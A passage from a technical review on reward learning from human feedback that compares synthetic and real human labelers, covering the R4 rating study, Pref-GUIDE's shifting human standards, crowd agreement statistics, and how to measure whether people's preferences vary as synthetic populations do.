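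Regret is also harder to compute than a sum of rewards, which takes one pass over the segment. Regret depends on $V^*$, which requires knowing the best possible behaviour from every state. On a simulated robot, researchers would have to train a strong agent first to approximate $V^*$. The highway labelers of Jiang and colleagues already relied on trained agents in a similar way.

People may also give some moments more weight than others, which neither rule allows for. When Kim, Park and colleagues trained their model on human labels, the weights it learned were highest at decisive events, such as a turn towards the goal or the ant flipping over. This fits the idea that people judge a clip by its most striking moments, but the evidence is indirect, because the model could learn such weights whenever they help it predict labels.

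The choice of rule matters for PREC's labelers too. They score only the movement within a 50-step segment, so they could give a good score to a robot that is still fairly steady but about to topple, while a person would probably call that segment bad.

### People rating single segments

Most comparisons of human and synthetic labels use pairs. For ratings of single segments, the closest evidence comes from a study of a method called R4. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate 100 segments each on one or both of two simulated tasks, Hopper and Reacher (in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target). The participants chose how many rating classes to use.

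R4 needs only the order of the classes. At each training step, the learner takes one trajectory from every class, ranks them by predicted reward and compares these ranks with the ratings. For example, suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model gives them ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = 0.67$$

The learner uses a smooth version of ranking, so small changes in the reward model change the loss gradually. It doesn't require the boundaries a person sets between one class and the next.

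The participants' ratings looked quite different from simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues produced simulated ratings by dividing the task's returns into bins and sampling equally from each bin. The participants used from 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one segment in a class. They also often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns, whereas the simulated labeler would have put those segments in the same or neighbouring classes.

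Even so, policies trained with R4 on human ratings performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings. R4 also beat White and colleagues' earlier rating method with both kinds of rating. On Reacher, the only offline task tested with both, a researcher would have chosen the same method from simulated ratings alone. This supports using simulated ratings to compare methods, but the evidence covers only two methods and a few participants.

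This gap may be much smaller than the one Metcalf and colleagues found late in training because the segments were easier to tell apart. R4's participants rated a fixed collection of segments, which probably ranged from clumsy to skilled movement, and separating bad from good may be enough to train a decent policy on such data. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd had to compare more and more similar segments as the robot improved.

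The ratings also can't show whether each participant got the behaviour they wanted. Kharyal and colleagues measured the final policies by the task's reward. A participant might have rated two segments with equal returns differently by mistake, or because one movement looked smoother. In the second case, a policy could score well on the task without moving as smoothly as that participant wanted.

People's good/bad labels would probably vary too, because those who use 4 classes and those who use 12 may well differ in strictness. PREC's labelers all share one threshold, so they are equally strict.

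### Standards that change during a session

Synthetic labelers usually keep the same hidden reward model throughout labeling, but in *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found signs that people don't. They used recordings of 50 people who watched agents learn three visual games: bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide-and-seek against one opponent. Each person gave continuous feedback between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes as they watched.

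In one person's recordings, Ji and Chen found moments at least 100 time steps apart that looked almost the same but had received very different feedback. For most of the 50 people, plots showed no clear link between how similar the moments were and what feedback they got. Ji and Chen suggest that people's expectations rise as the agent learns. In a treasure hunt, someone may first reward an agent for exploring and later penalise the same wandering because the agent should be heading for the treasure.

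Inattention could also produce inconsistent feedback. To reduce both problems, Ji and Chen compare moments only within a window of ten consecutive judgments, or five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs. If two judgments differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Policies did worse when the learner compared moments from the whole session, which supports the idea that people are more consistent over a few seconds than over several minutes.

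The researchers then fitted a separate reward model to each person's feedback and used all 50 models to relabel every pair. If 30 models score the first segment higher, the new label is 0.6. On the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, policies trained on these labels beat those trained on one model fitted to everyone's data, and even those trained on rewards designed by experts. In bowling, the single model did better.

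Ji and Chen also compared the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests with the 15 who scored lowest, out of 50 in total. The reward models of the two groups agreed with the majority almost equally often, although earlier work had found that the top group gave more useful feedback. Each group made up 30% of the people. The top group accounted for between 29.9% and 31.0% of the winning votes, and the lowest group for between 29.0% and 30.0%.

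The study has no synthetic labelers for comparison, so it can't show whether changing standards alter the ranking of methods. A simulation with a gradually rising threshold could test this.

### Do people differ as synthetic populations do?

The people in these studies had a common goal. Metcalf and colleagues gave their crowd one description of each task and reduced 50 answers to one label. The participants who rated segments for R4 and the evaluators in *Pref-GUIDE* also judged agents by shared tasks. These experiments test a single synthetic labeler, or a crowd meant to want the same thing. They don't test whether real people's preferences vary like those of the labelers in the PREC and CurriPO experiments, which included no real users.

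They do show how much people can disagree when pursuing the same goal. We can roughly interpret Metcalf and colleagues' values of κ by assuming that people had only two possible answers, both equally common, and that all pairs were equally difficult. A κ of 0.1 would then mean that two people agree on 55% of pairs, as they would if each independently made mistakes 34% of the time. A κ of 0.45 would mean 72.5% agreement and mistakes 16% of the time. A study of differing preferences would have to distinguish them from this disagreement, or its clusters might group people by chance errors.

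The same problem affects the real crowd in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, whose labels no method could predict well. The researchers suspected that people in the crowd had different preferences, but the low agreement in Metcalf and colleagues' first round shows that people who share a goal could produce labels almost as hard to predict.

Real people might also be unable to act on some of the preferences that researchers program into synthetic labelers. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a video can't see torque. PREC's labelers weigh energy efficiency on the walker and the Hopper. If that measure depends on torque, a person who cares about efficiency would have to guess it from visible signs, such as how hard the legs seem to work. Two people who value efficiency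 differently might then give more similar labels than the programs do.

People may also combine qualities without trading them off as a weighted average does. Under the instructions for the Ant, for example, speed counted only as a tie-breaker.

Fitting preference weights to real people would show whether the simulated populations are realistic. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* estimates similar coefficients for people's preferences about text, but those can't show how people weigh a robot's stability against its energy use. To measure that, researchers could ask 30 people to label the same few hundred segments, fit a set of weights and a threshold to each person's answers, and check how well these predict held-out labels. They could then compare the spread of the fitted weights with that of the simulated ones.

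The comparison would have to allow for errors in the fitted weights, because these errors make people look more different than they are. Suppose one fitted weight has a standard deviation of 0.25 across people, and the typical error in estimating it is 0.20. If the errors are independent of the true weights, the true standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 - 0.20^2} = 0.15$$

Weights spread evenly over the triangle have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the fitted weights would look as if they came from an evenly spread population, even though the real people were much more alike. The researchers could estimate the error and correct for it by asking each person for a second set of labels.
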